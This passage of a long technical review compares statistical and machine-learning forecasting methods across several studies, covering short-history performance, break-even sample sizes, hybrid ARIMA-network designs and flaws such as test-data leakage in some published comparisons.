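| LSTM | 1.84 | 11.67 | 0.72 | – | – |

Seven of the ten machine-learning methods had a higher one-step MASE than Naive 2. The fit column suggests that overfitting was one cause. The regression tree fitted the training months much more closely than ARIMA did, but its one-step MASE was more than 50% higher than ARIMA's. Makridakis and colleagues note that their ARIMA procedure penalises each parameter, whereas the networks had no stopping rule for training except a limit of 500 iterations.

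The 18-month results are closer than the paper's conclusion suggests. By MASE, the Bayesian network, whose prior assumptions act much like weight decay, was just behind ETS and ahead of two simpler smoothing methods. By sMAPE, it trailed every statistical method except Naive 2. The plain network had its lowest MASE, 0.96, when it forecast one month at a time and used each forecast as input for the next. A network with 18 outputs scored 1.08, and 18 separate networks, one for each horizon, scored 1.01. Both have fewer windows to learn from.

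### Objections to the data and the settings

Critics raised several objections to the comparison. A commenter on *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, a post about the paper on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, pointed out that most of the statistical methods were included because they had done well in M3, which also supplied the test data. This probably inflated their results. But it can't explain the whole gap between the statistical and machine-learning methods, because the automatic ARIMA and ETS procedures were chosen on the basis of later studies and did equally well.

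The same reader objected to the software used for the machine-learning models. Two of the networks ran on a package that wraps a simulator whose latest version seems to date from 1995. The recurrent networks also had odd settings: three lags, six units and, in the simple recurrent network, linear activations throughout. A recurrent network with linear activations can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, so it could not have learned a nonlinear pattern however long the series was.

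Makridakis and colleagues tested ten versions of the preprocessed data on the plain network, compared the forecasts for the held-out months, and used one of the best versions for all ten learners. This amounts to tuning the plain network on the test data, which gave it an advantage and may have put the other nine at a disadvantage. The choice of preprocessing matters a good deal, because removing seasonality alone cut the plain network's one-step MASE from 0.67 to 0.57.

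An earlier contest, which Crone, Hibon and Nikolopoulos reported in 2011, makes it less likely that the neural networks lost because of poor tuning. It compared 22 neural and related methods with 11 statistical ones on a subset of the monthly M3 series. According to Makridakis and colleagues, none of the 22 beat the statistical method Theta, whose error (sMAPE) was 14.89, against 15.18 for the best network. However, the entries predate most modern network designs.

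The lasting objection to the 2018 study is that its series were too short. *ModelRadar* (2025), a paper on evaluating forecasts, calls the study biased towards small samples, on which neural networks have far too many parameters. Makridakis and colleagues had themselves warned that training may be "difficult or even impossible" on short series, and asked for tests on much longer ones.

### Learning curves from 18 to 1,000 observations

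Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019), in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, tested this on 90 series from many fields, each cut to 1,000 observations. They trained ten methods on the first 18 values of each series to forecast the 19th, then on the first 19 to forecast the 20th, and so on to the end. At each step they ranked the methods by error on each series and averaged the ranks over the 90 series. Plotting average rank against training length gives a learning curve.

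The five statistical methods were ARIMA, ETS, Theta, the seasonal naive forecast and TBATS, a form of exponential smoothing for complicated seasonal patterns. The five machine-learning methods were a rule-based regression, a random forest, a Gaussian process, a method that joins short line segments, and a penalised linear regression. Each machine-learning method used ten lags, with settings chosen on validation data.

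In one-step-ahead forecasts, the statistical methods ranked better than the machine-learning methods when training data were scarce, and worse when they were more plentiful. This held when Cerqueira and colleagues dropped the seasonal naive forecast, whose poor ranks had worsened the statistical average. They report that statistical methods led for training sets of up to 144 observations, but 144 is the length they give for the longest M3 series, which they marked on the chart with a vertical line. They give no figure for where the curves cross, and they smoothed the ranks over 50 training lengths, which would blur the crossing.

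The lead was also small. With ten methods, the mean rank is 5.5. Across all lengths, the best learner, the rule-based regression, had an average rank of 5.11 for one-step-ahead forecasts, and the seasonal naive forecast was last at 6.28. Ranks also do not show by how much one method beats another.

When forecasting 18 steps ahead, the machine-learning models caught up with the statistical methods but did not pass them, even with nearly 1,000 observations. ARIMA had the best average rank, 4.77, followed by the rule-based regression at 4.95 and the penalised linear regression at 4.97. Cerqueira and colleagues suggest that the models may need still more data for distant forecasts, which are more uncertain. The models also used each forecast as an input for the next, and Cerqueira and colleagues suggest that another way of producing the 18 forecasts might have worked better, although the alternatives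 had done worse on the short M3 series.

*Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting* (2026), which includes a case study of COVID-19 in Ontario, reports a different pattern. ARIMA's error rose more steeply with the forecast horizon than those of a random forest and XGBoost, a boosted-tree method. But ARIMA adapted faster once the training data included observations from after a turning point. Because the errors in this comparison are rescaled to a common range, they show how fast each model's forecasts worsened but not which model was more accurate.

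Cerqueira and colleagues' experiment included no neural networks or boosted trees, so it does not settle the dispute about neural networks. One of its five learners is a linear model with a penalty, which many statisticians would call a statistical method. Cerqueira and colleagues concede that the split between machine learning and statistical methods is "often a bit artificial".

The experiment is also a poor guide to monthly sales. Few monthly business series could qualify for it, because a thousand months is 83 years. Its 90 series come at various frequencies, and the first 144 values of a daily series cover less than five months. That is about 20 weekly cycles and no complete year, whereas 144 monthly values cover 12 full years.

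### Series on which learners stayed behind

If 144 observations were a general threshold, machine-learning models should do well on monthly series of two or three hundred values. *Human Vs. Machines* (Steinmeister and Pauly, 2024) provides a check by forecasting monthly sales for 110 categories of semiconductors, with histories of 92 to 392 months. It compares the results with the official forecasts of World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, an industry data provider. The next table gives the mean absolute errors of forecasts two months ahead, divided by the official forecasts' error.

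| Months of history | Seasonal ARIMA | ETS | Gaussian process | Random forest | Support vector regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92–284 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 1.16 |
| 296–359 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 1.39 |
| 392 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 1.36 |

The random forest performed worse than both statistical methods in every group, and the gap between it and ARIMA was widest for the longest series. The Gaussian process performed about as well as the statistical methods at every length. So the choice of machine-learning method mattered more than the number of months.

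The groups contain different products, so the effect of history length is hard to isolate. The longest histories tend to be for broad categories with large sales, which dominate an average error in dollars. Percentage error removes that effect. By that measure, the random forest's error was 18% above ARIMA's in the shortest group and 23% above it in the longest, so the gap still did not narrow with longer histories.

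Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, covered a much wider range of lengths. They fitted a seasonal naive forecast, ETS, ARIMA and XGBoost to 30 data sets with 26 to 316,224 training observations. With all the training data, ARIMA was best on 11 data sets, the seasonal naive forecast on seven, and ETS and XGBoost on six each.

XGBoost did not win on any of the 12 data sets with fewer than 474 training observations, and it won on five of the 16 with more than 4,000. Boosted trees therefore seem to need a long history to win, but a long history is often not enough. On an exchange-rate series with 4,552 training values, no other method tested beat repeating earlier values, and on a wind-farm series with more than 300,000, ARIMA was best.

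Jerome and Simon's set-up put both XGBoost and the statistical methods at a disadvantage. They did not tune XGBoost, and they trained it on raw values without removing the trend, which hurts tree models on growing series. This partly explains why XGBoost had the worst mean MASE of the four methods, 2.43. They also fitted ARIMA and ETS to at most the latest 200 values, so these methods could not use long histories. Many of the data sets are averages of up to 200 series, and averaging removes much of the noise that makes single series hard to forecast.

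### A controlled test on M4 series

The most detailed evidence on short histories comes from the SynForecast study, which Sprangers and colleagues published in November 2026. They used series at five frequencies from M4, a 2018 contest with 100,000 series. For each frequency, they tested six history lengths, from a few dozen recent values to the full record. They ran each test on 300 series and repeated it 30 times with new samples of series and random seeds.

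The two learners tested were NHITS, a neural network with 156,000 to 191,000 parameters in this test, and LightGBM, which builds boosted trees. Both received an input window as long as the forecast horizon, which was eight quarters, 18 months, 13 weeks, 14 days or 48 hours. NHITS trained for a fixed 300 steps, without validation data or tuning. The software normally fits one model to a whole collection of series, so the learners probably drew on all 300 series at once. A network trained on only one of those short series would probably do worse.

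The table gives the mean MASE for the shortest history and the full history. The columns for the machine-learning models show the best result among several training methods, including pre-training on simulated series.

| Frequency | History | Seasonal naive | Automatic ETS | NHITS | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 96 | 1.293 | 1.839 | 2.065 | about 1.75 |
| Hourly | full | 1.195 | 1.603 | 1.412 | 1.443 |
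| Daily | 28 | 1.490 | 1.229 | 1.418 | 1.390 |
| Daily | full | 1.441 | 1.205 | 1.150 | 1.332 |
| Weekly | 104 | 1.151 | 0.723 | 0.777 | 0.793 |
| Weekly | full | 1.218 | 0.572 | 0.581 | 0.616 |
| Monthly | 36 | 1.393 | 1.152 | 1.496 | 1.410 |
| Monthly | full | 1.260 | 0.953 | 1.178 | 1.149 |
| Quarterly | 16 | 1.522 | 1.243 | 1.710 | 1.695 |
| Quarterly | full | 1.595 | 1.161 | 1.552 | 1.617 |

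The LightGBM figure for 96 hours is a calculation from ratios that Sprangers and colleagues report for that history.

A statistical method had the lowest error in nine of the ten rows. ETS was best in seven, and the seasonal naive forecast was best in the two hourly ones. The exception is daily data at full history, where NHITS led by 0.055 with a standard error of 0.032, a lead that could easily be due to chance.

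The monthly row with 36 observations matches the shop's training data in the running example. In that row, neither learner beat repeating last year's values. The NHITS score there comes from training on simulated series. When trained only on the M4 series, NHITS had a MASE of about 2.0, against 1.15 for ETS. The margins are smaller for weekly data, where the best learner trailed ETS by about 2% at full history, and more tuning might have reversed that result.

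### How far the training budget explains the gap

Sprangers and colleagues also trained NHITS for longer, 1,000 steps, on ten of the 30 repetitions. The longer training cut the error by 16 to 23% on hourly series of 144 observations or more. At full history, NHITS then roughly matched the seasonal naive forecast, with an error of 1.192 against 1.188, so undertraining caused most of its shortfall on hourly data. At the other frequencies, the longer training raised the error at most of the shorter histories, by up to 5.3%, and changed it by no more than 2.2% at full history.

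More steps therefore don't fix the learners' poor accuracy on short monthly or quarterly series. But choosing the number of steps on validation data might work better than either budget, if the series is long enough to set some data aside.

The short weekly window and the lack of calendar information may also have made the learners less accurate. ETS, by contrast, chose its own form for each series. Sprangers and colleagues warn that the margins describe these configurations and don't isolate the effect of method type. Their short histories were the latest values of established series, and a product in its first months on sale may behave differently.

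The neural network, NHITS, did win in one case on simulated data. The test used panels of 300 monthly series, each 144 observations long, generated from a seasonal ARIMA process, and the models forecast the last 18 values. NHITS had a MASE of 0.716, against 0.807 for ETS and 1.012 for the seasonal naive forecast. The series in a panel all came from the same kind of process, which may help a model that learns from many series together.

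They then added a sudden level shift of three standard deviations six months before the forecast date. The MASE of NHITS rose by 1.39, that of the seasonal naive forecast by 1.14 and that of ETS by only 0.15. NHITS took only the last 18 values as input, and a shift inside that window badly disrupted its forecasts. When the shift came 36 months before the forecast, NHITS was almost unaffected.

### Training in advance on simulated series

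Sprangers and colleagues also trained both learners on simulated series alone and applied them to M4 without further training. They did better than the same networks trained on the M4 series when histories were short, and worse when histories were long. The crossover is the history length at which the two approaches did equally well. The last two columns give it in seasonal cycles and in forecast horizons.

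| Frequency | Change in NHITS error, shortest history | Change, full history | Crossover, observations | In seasonal cycles | In horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | −32.5% | +7.3% | 84 | 20.9 | 10.5 |
| Monthly | −26.1% | +8.9% | 172 | 14.3 | 9.5 |
| Weekly | −6.5% | +17.2% | 220 | 4.2 | 16.9 |
| Daily | −34.1% | +17.4% | 317 | 45.3 | 22.6 |

These crossovers are between two versions of one network, so they don't show how long a series must be for machine learning to beat statistical methods. At the non-hourly frequencies, ETS beat both versions on the shortest histories.

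If a simple rule governed the crossover, one of the last three columns should be nearly constant. Before running the experiment, Sprangers and colleagues set a criterion: a column's standard deviation had to be below 25% of its mean, and the next-best column had to vary at least twice as much. No column met it. The standard deviation was 41% of the mean for horizons, 49% for observations and 82% for cycles. No column met the criterion for LightGBM either, with crossovers between 66 and 263 observations. Increasing training to 1,000 steps moved the four NHITS crossovers to 83, 169, 236 and 328 observations.

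The table shows no crossover for hourly data because training on simulated series gave a higher error than ordinary training at every length. The error was 51% higher at 96 observations and 4.6 times as high at full history. The simulated series almost entirely lacked the daily cycle that dominates real hourly data. When Sprangers and colleagues added daily and weekly cycles, the error of the pretrained models fell by 43 to 63%, and NHITS then showed a crossover at 323 observations. Its error was still 1.3 to 2 times that of the seasonal naive forecast.

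The mix of simulated series mattered much less at the other frequencies. Removing the ordinary statistical processes, such as seasonal ARIMA and exponential smoothing, raised the error by about 2%. Removing any other family of processes changed it by about 1% or less.

Sprangers and colleagues trained the pretrained network for another 300 steps on the target M4 series, at a tenth of the original learning rate. With full histories, this cut the error by 9 to 13% at the four non-hourly frequencies. With the shortest quarterly, monthly and daily histories, it raised the error by 26 to 45%, although the network still did better than one trained from scratch. A fixed number of steps is a poor choice here. With a few dozen values per series, the best number may be zero, but Sprangers and colleagues did not test a way to choose it.

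### Why no minimum length fits every series

The large-sample rule from the previous section gives a rough formula for the break-even length. Suppose a statistical method has $k_S$ parameters and a learner has $k_L$ effective parameters, which is a larger number. Each also misses some of the true pattern, and this adds $b_S$ and $b_L$ to their squared errors. Their expected errors on new data are then

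$$b_S + \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{k_S}{n}\right) \qquad\text{and}\qquad b_L + \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{k_L}{n}\right)$$

and they are equal when

$$n^* = \frac{\sigma^2\,(k_L-k_S)}{b_S-b_L}$$

If a learner has 20 more effective parameters than a simple method and captures a pattern the simple method misses, it breaks even at 200 observations when that pattern is worth 10% of the noise variance. When the pattern is worth 2%, it breaks even at 1,000. If the simple method already has the right form, there is no extra pattern to capture and the learner never breaks even. The rule understates estimation error when there are many parameters, so the real break-even points would probably be higher.

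Every quantity in the formula varies between problems. More noise raises $n^*$. Heavier regularisation lowers $k_L$, which may be how the Gaussian process kept up on the semiconductor series, but it can also raise $b_L$. A longer horizon changes both the noise and the errors from a wrong form. The number of observations alone doesn't account for these differences, which is consistent with the range of results above. Cerqueira and colleagues decline to name a sufficient sample size because the amount of data needed depends on the complexity of both the problem and the algorithm.

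Jerome and Simon tested whether features of a series could predict a related threshold, the length at which the best of their four conventional methods catches up with pretrained models. On the data sets where this happened, it took between 21 and 22,177 observations. They trained a classifier on series length, seasonal strength, noise and autocorrelation to predict whether the conventional method would catch up early, late or never. It was right for 40% of the data sets, whereas always guessing "never" would have been right for 53%. Thirty data sets are few for such a test, and a larger collection might reveal a usable rule.

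Statistical methods also need a minimum amount of history, especially to model seasonality. In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) simulated series of 24, 48, 96 and 200 observations and forecast the next 12. With 24 monthly values, or two yearly cycles, automatic ARIMA and ETS chose non-seasonal models even when a seasonal ARIMA or ETS process had generated the data. The classical methods made their largest errors in these two-cycle cases. When these cases were excluded, automatic ARIMA's error was never more than 1.62 times that of the best method.

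For the shop with 36 training months, the formula implies that a learner with 20 extra effective parameters would have to capture a pattern that the simple method misses and that is larger than half the noise variance. A seasonal pattern could be that large, but seasonal exponential smoothing and the seasonal naive forecast already use it, so the learner would need to find another pattern of that size.

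## How do hybrid models split the work, and when does the second stage help?

With only 36 months of sales, a machine-learning model that must learn the seasonal pattern itself has little chance of beating seasonal exponential smoothing. In a hybrid, a statistical model first fits the level, trend and season with a few parameters, and a machine-learning model is then trained on the residuals. This second model can be smaller because the first has already captured the main patterns. But if the first stage fits well, the residuals may be almost pure noise, and training on noise makes the forecast worse.

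### ARIMA first, then a network

Zhang (2003), in *Time series forecasting using a hybrid ARIMA and neural network model*, treated a series as the sum of a linear part and a nonlinear part, $y_t = L_t + N_t$. The forecaster proceeds in four steps:

1. Fit an ARIMA model and compute its fitted values $\hat L_t$.
2. Subtract them from the data to get the residuals $e_t = y_t - \hat L_t$.
3. Train a network to predict each residual from the few residuals before it.
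4. Add the network's forecast of the next residual to the ARIMA forecast.

A well-chosen ARIMA model leaves residuals that are nearly uncorrelated, so a weighted sum of past residuals can barely predict the next one. Uncorrelated residuals can still depend on one another. Suppose sales exceed the ARIMA forecast whenever the two previous residuals had the same sign. A small neural network can detect this pattern, but a weighted sum can't, because two positive residuals have the same effect as two negative ones.

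In the running example, a network with three past residuals as inputs and two hidden units has 11 weights, compared with 113 for the 12-8-1 network. The smaller network can train on 33 windows from the 36 training months, instead of 24. The hybrid model also has the first stage's parameters.

Zhang's model adds the two parts, so it can't capture interactions between them, such as forecast errors that grow with the level of sales. Khashei and Bijari (2011), in *A novel hybridization of artificial neural networks and ARIMA models*, therefore gave the network past values of the series, past residuals and the ARIMA forecast, and let it learn how to combine them. *Improving forecasting accuracy of time series data* (Büyükşahin and Ertekin, 2018) reports that Khashei and Bijari also doubted that residuals always contain a usable nonlinear pattern, and advised against using them as the only input.

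This design doesn't reduce the number of parameters, since it adds inputs to the network. Panja, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic AutoRegressive Neural Networks for Accurate Long-range Forecasting*, use a similar design that takes past values and past residuals but not the ARIMA forecast. They set the number of hidden units to about half the number of inputs. The network has 33 weights with three past values and three residuals, and 243 with ten of each, the usual upper limit. Panja and colleagues write that their model will generally do no worse than ARIMA or a network alone. That can hold on the training data, where a larger model can approximate either of them, but it doesn't hold on new data, because each extra weight makes overfitting more likely.

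### Estimating the network and the errors together

Jensen and Koopman (2026), in *Neural networks for nonlinear regression with serially correlated disturbances*, reverse Zhang's order. A network predicts the series from other known variables, such as prices or promotions, and an ARMA process (ARIMA without the differencing) describes the errors. In the simplest case,

$$y_t = f(x_t) + u_t, \qquad u_t = \phi u_{t-1} + e_t$$

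where $f$ is the network, $x_t$ holds the known variables and $e_t$ is uncorrelated noise. Training the network first and modelling $u_t$ afterwards is wasteful. A long run of high errors can look like an effect of $x$, and the network may fit it. Subtracting $\phi$ times the previous month's equation removes the correlation:

$$y_t - \phi y_{t-1} = f(x_t) - \phi f(x_{t-1}) + e_t$$

The algorithm trains the network to minimise the squared errors of this transformed equation for one value of $\phi$, repeats this for other values, and keeps the $\phi$ and network with the lowest total squared error. Jensen and Koopman apply the same idea to ARMA processes with several terms.

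A hybrid model saves parameters because its error process handles dependence over time, which a network would usually handle with lagged inputs. With four known variables, adding two lags of each and two past values of the series raises the number of inputs from 4 to 14, which adds 320 weights to a first layer of 32 units. The most common error process in Jensen and Koopman's application has three parameters. Their network is still large, at about 700 weights, and depends on early stopping.

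In simulations with 250 to 5,000 observations, the joint method beat networks with lagged inputs in most runs. Its lead grew with series length and signal strength, so it was smallest on short, noisy series, where it would be most useful. Jensen and Koopman also predicted daily cloud cover at 861 places around the Mediterranean, with 5,370 days of data for each. The joint model was significantly more accurate than an ordinary linear regression at most places. Its advantage over a linear regression with ARMA errors was clearest in the mountains.

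The test supplied each day's actual temperature, humidity and pressure, so it measures how well the model explains cloud cover, not how well it forecasts. A shop could use the design if it already knew next year's prices and promotions, but with only past sales, $f$ has no inputs.

### The M4 winner: smoothing per series, network across series

Slawek Smyl, then a data scientist at Uber, won the M4 contest with ES-RNN, which joins exponential smoothing to a recurrent neural network, the family that includes LSTMs. For a seasonal series the forecast has the form

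$$\hat y_{t+h} = l_t \times s_{t+h} \times \exp\big(\text{NN}_h(x_t)\big)$$

where $l_t$ is the smoothed level, $s_{t+h}$ is the seasonal factor for the month in question, and $x_t$ contains the logarithms of recent values after division by level and season. The network supplies the trend and any other pattern in these rescaled values.

The model has only 14 parameters specific to each monthly series: a smoothing parameter for the level, another for the season, and 12 starting seasonal factors. Seasonal exponential smoothing needs roughly as many. Many series share the network's weights, and M4 had 48,000 monthly series to estimate them from. Smyl trained both sets of parameters together, so the smoothing could adapt to what the network did well.

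ES-RNN's symmetric percentage error was almost 10% lower than the contest benchmark's. The benchmark was an average of three exponential smoothing methods, and none of the six entries that used only machine learning beat it. The organisers held back the test values until the contest ended, so nobody could tune a model on them. But Smyl also averaged the forecasts of several networks, so the contest doesn't show how much of the lead came from the hybrid design.

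### When a correction lowers the error

In the designs that add a correction to a finished forecast, the question is whether the residual is predictable enough to repay the cost of estimating the correction. Lian, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Simplification Is Not Predictive Simplification*, write the next residual as

$$e_{t+1} = g(z_t) + u_{t+1}$$

where $g$ is the part that information at time $t$ can predict and $u$ is noise. The ratio $\text{Var}(g)/\text{Var}(u)$ is the residual's signal-to-noise ratio.

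Leaving the first forecast alone gives an expected squared error of $\text{Var}(g) + \text{Var}(u)$. A least-squares correction of the right form, with $k$ parameters and $n$ training examples, removes $g$ but adds estimation error. By the large-sample rule its expected squared error is $\text{Var}(u)(1 + k/n)$. The correction therefore helps only if

$$\frac{\text{Var}(g)}{\text{Var}(u)} > \frac{k}{n}$$

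A second stage with five parameters, fitted to 100 residuals, helps only if the variance of the residuals' predictable part exceeds 5% of the noise variance. The same rule with one parameter and 36 examples gives the break-even coefficient of 0.16.

The exact rule replaces $k/n$ with $k/(n-k-1)$, which makes it stricter when data are scarce. The table gives the signal-to-noise ratio at which a correction neither helps nor hurts.

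| Parameters in the correction | 33 residuals | 100 residuals | 1,000 residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 19% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 11 | 52% | 13% | 1.1% |
| 33 | no finite value | 50% | 3.4% |

For the 11-weight network to improve the shop's forecast, the predictable part of the residuals would have to be at least half as large as the noise, even though a sensible first stage has already removed the season and the trend. Early stopping or weight decay lowers this threshold by reducing the effective number of parameters. A correction of the wrong form raises it, so one that can capture only half of $g$ needs a predictable part about twice as large.

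The fit on the training residuals is a poor guide to whether the condition holds. At the break-even point, a five-parameter correction fitted to 100 residuals lowers the training error by almost 10% but does not reduce the error on new data.

The training residuals are also smaller than the forecast errors that the second stage has to correct. When the first stage is a 12-lag autoregression, the residuals have less than half the variance of those errors. A forecaster can avoid this mismatch by training the learner on one-step forecast errors from a rolling origin, but a 36-month series with a first origin at month 24 gives only 12 such errors.

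A correction also helps less the further ahead the forecast is. If neighbouring residuals have a correlation of 0.3, the latest residual explains 9% of the variance one month ahead but less than 1% two months ahead. The shop's forecast for the coming year could gain from such a correction in January but hardly at all after that.

### A strong first stage and a harmful correction

Lian and colleagues tested the residual design on stock-market volatility. They used hourly prices from January 2020 to January 2023 for three index funds and two companies, AMD and Exxon Mobil, with more than 4,500 observations for each. The target was the logarithm of the sum of the last six squared hourly returns, forecast one hour ahead.

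Their first stage was a linear regression with four coefficients: a constant and one each for the current value, the average of the last three values, and the average of the last six. It resembles the HAR model, a standard tool for forecasting volatility from averages over several time spans. The second stage was an LSTM that received only the regression's past residuals. For comparison, they trained the same kind of LSTM on the volatility series itself. They initially trained all the models on the first 60% of each series and updated them every six observations.

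The first stage worked very well by the usual diagnostics. Its fitted residuals had about 82% less variance than the target, and the correlation between neighbouring residuals was 0.009. On new data, its errors had 74% less variance than the target and a neighbouring correlation of −0.02. Adding the LSTM still raised the mean squared error for every asset.

| Asset | Linear first stage | First stage plus LSTM on residuals | LSTM alone |
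|---|---|---|---|
| SPY (S&P 500 fund) | 0.307 | 0.344 | 0.271 |
| QQQ (Nasdaq-100 fund) | 0.318 | 0.364 | 0.255 |
| IWM (small-company fund) | 0.261 | 0.319 | 0.226 |
| AMD | 0.296 | 0.360 | 0.254 |
| Exxon Mobil | 0.343 | 0.409 | 0.318 |
| Average | 0.3049 | 0.3594 | 0.2649 |

The average error rose by 17.9%, and the increase was statistically significant for all five assets. The hybrid even did worse than a forecast that repeats the last value. It took 353 seconds to run, compared with 3 seconds for the linear model.

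Lian and colleagues tried nine combinations of network size and input length and kept the one with the lowest error over the evaluation period itself. This favours the networks, yet the hybrid still lost to a regression with no settings to choose, which makes the harm more convincing. The LSTM trained on the raw series had the same advantage, so its lead over the regression is probably somewhat too large.

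The way the target was built also helped the plain LSTM. Each target is the sum of six squared returns, and neighbouring targets share five of them, so much of the next value is already known. A network that receives a run of past values can partly infer which return is about to drop out of the sum.

The same overlap probably explains why the first-stage regression's errors had a correlation of −0.37 with the errors six hours earlier. A large return pushes the sum above its forecast when it enters, and the sum falls below its forecast when that return leaves six observations later. Lian and colleagues don't settle on one cause.

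A correlation of −0.37 means that the error six steps back explains about 14% of the variance of the next one. A correction with a single coefficient could use this to lower the average error from 0.305 to roughly 0.263, level with the plain LSTM. With about 2,800 examples in the first training window, the correction would break even by explaining less than 0.1% of the variance. Lian and colleagues did not try such a correction. They tested the LSTM with 5, 10 or 20 past residuals as input, and they report that the longer histories were not selected. With only five residuals, the network never received the one from six steps back.

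So the residuals were predictable, but not from the inputs that the chosen networks had. Those networks also had many weights to estimate, between 1,200 and 17,000 for an LSTM of the sizes in the grid. The 17.9% rise in error is what the large-sample rule predicts for a useless correction with 500 to 800 effective parameters at these sample sizes. Lian and colleagues stopped training when the training loss stopped improving, which cannot detect overfitting.

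The network was trained on fitted residuals but applied to real forecast errors, which may have added to the damage, though the two differ very little when four coefficients are estimated from thousands of observations. On a short series, the difference would be much larger, and each network weight would add much more estimation error. The result comes from one kind of network and one unusual target, but it refutes the assumption that small, uncorrelated residuals are easy for a network to model.

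### Three forecasts of jet-fuel demand

Contini, Cacciarelli and Kulahci (2025), in *Data-driven jet fuel demand forecasting*, applied Zhang's design to daily fuel purchases at Copenhagen Airport. They forecast three consecutive 30-day periods and chose the settings on separate validation data. The first stage was a seasonal ARIMA model, which also used flight schedules and customer data when forecasting the airport total. The table gives root-mean-square errors on rescaled data.

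| Series | First stage | First stage plus LSTM on residuals | LSTM alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A national flag carrier | 0.971 | 0.975 | 1.030 |
| A low-cost carrier | 0.253 | 0.443 | 0.248 |
| All the supplier's customers | 0.516 | 0.543 | 0.552 |

The hybrid was less accurate than its first stage alone in all three cases, slightly for the flag carrier and by 75% for the low-cost carrier. Contini and colleagues conclude that the flag carrier's residuals were mostly unpredictable noise. The 30-day horizon makes the hybrid's lower accuracy likely, because a network has no recent residuals to work from after the first few days.

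For the airport total, the hybrid beat every model in the comparison except its own first stage. A study that compared it only with a plain ARIMA model and an LSTM would have ranked the hybrid first. Comparing the hybrid with its first stage alone shows whether the correction helped, but papers that propose hybrids don't always stress this comparison.

### How the winning hybrids were tested

Büyükşahin and Ertekin do include it. They compared six methods on four series: yearly sunspot counts (288 values), yearly lynx trappings in Canada (114), the weekly pound–dollar rate (731) and daily Turkish electricity prices (581). They used each method to forecast one step ahead and averaged 50 runs of every method that contained a network. The errors below are MASE.

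| Series | ARIMA | Network | Zhang | Khashei and Bijari | Büyükşahin and Ertekin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunspots | 0.591 | 0.629 | 0.581 | 0.470 | 0.463 |
| Lynx | 0.593 | 0.619 | 0.497 | 0.508 | 0.502 |
| Pound–dollar | 1.103 | 1.085 | 1.087 | 1.028 | 1.025 |
| Electricity | 1.054 | 1.048 | 0.999 | 1.031 | 0.980 |

Their own method splits the series with a moving average, forecasts the smooth part with ARIMA, and feeds that forecast, past values and past remainders into a neural network. Every hybrid in the table beat ARIMA on every series. Zhang's hybrid improved on ARIMA by under 2% on the sunspots and the exchange rate, 5% on electricity and 16% on the lynx.

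Of the four series, only the lynx series is short by the standards of monthly business data. It has 100 training years and 14 test years. Büyükşahin and Ertekin's network for it has nine inputs and nine hidden units, and therefore 100 weights, one for each training year. By the $k/n$ condition, this network should do badly unless training stops it from using most of its weights or the series has a strong nonlinear pattern. The lynx population rises and falls in a ten-year cycle, so it is plausible that much of the series is predictable, but 14 forecasts are not many to confirm this with.

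The choice of series weakens the evidence more. Zhang first tested his hybrid on the sunspot, lynx and pound–dollar series, and Khashei and Bijari and others then used the same series with the same training and test years. Anyone who designs a hybrid for these data can therefore know in advance which test values earlier methods missed. The electricity prices were new, and on them the three hybrids in the table improved on ARIMA by 2 to 7%.

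Büyükşahin and Ertekin report much larger gains from a further step, empirical mode decomposition, which separates a series into fast and slow oscillations. With it, the error of plain ARIMA on the pound–dollar rate fell by two thirds. They had modelled this rate as a random walk, for which the last value is the best forecast, so a gain of that size is suspicious. The method draws curves through a series' peaks and troughs, so the pieces at any date depend on later values. Büyükşahin and Ertekin describe decomposing the original series before forecasting the pieces. If the decomposition covered the test period, the models received information from the future.

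A subtler leak affects *Traditional Prediction Techniques and Machine Learning Approaches for Financial Time Series Analysis* by Cappello, Congedi and colleagues (2025). They forecast the share price of the bank Unicredit, the price of Bitcoin and the euro–dollar rate one day ahead. Their hybrid averages forecasts from ARIMA and a neural network, using weights, and has no residual stage. The network is either an LSTM or its simpler relative, the GRU. They report that the hybrid's mean absolute error was 1 to 6% lower than ARIMA's.

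Cappello and colleagues estimated the combining weights on the last tenth of the data, which they call the test set, and for Unicredit they also used it to compare network sizes. The final scores come from a later trial of 22 days, or 30 for Bitcoin. Using the "test set" as validation data in this way would be acceptable if all the weights were fixed before the trial began. But one weight changes every day, and the published formula computes it from the two models' errors on the day being forecast. The closer model gets all of that weight if both forecasts are too high or both too low, and the larger share if the true price lies between them. Nobody can calculate this weight before the price is known, so the gains over ARIMA are not evidence that the hybrid would forecast better in use.

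The significance tests in the same paper are hard to reconcile with its error table. In five comparisons, the test statistic implies that the new hybrid has the larger average error, but the table shows that it has the smaller one.

The trial also included Zhang's design, which doesn't use the faulty weight. On Unicredit, its mean absolute error was 2% below ARIMA's with either network. On Bitcoin, it was 1% above ARIMA's with the LSTM and 5% above with the GRU. On the exchange rate, its percentage error equalled ARIMA's with the LSTM and was 16% higher with the GRU. A month of daily prices is too little data to tell differences of a few per cent from luck, but the two-stage hybrid showed no clear advantage here.

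The M4 result is stronger evidence than any of these because the test was blind and covered 100,000 series. However, it supports a design whose network learns from thousands of series at once, and is only weak evidence about how well a network trained on the residuals of a single series would work.

### Correcting only where the correction has proved itself

A forecaster who doesn't know the signal-to-noise ratio of the residuals can still check whether a correction helps on data that neither stage has used. Xie, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Residual Correction via Selective Deployment for Time Series Forecasting*, make this check part of the method. They leave the original forecaster unchanged and proceed as follows:

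1. Fit a ridge regression to the forecaster's residuals.
2. Train a small network on the same inputs to refine the regression's correction, and cap the size of its adjustments at a limit set on validation data.
3. For each variable and each step of the horizon, compare three forecasts on the validation data: the original, the original plus the ridge correction, and the original plus both corrections.
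4. Keep the forecast with the lowest validation error, but return to the original if the improvement is smaller than 0.01.
5. Fix these choices before the test period.

The original forecast is always among the candidates, so the chosen forecast can't do worse than the original on the validation data. Xie and colleagues note that the same is not guaranteed on the test data.

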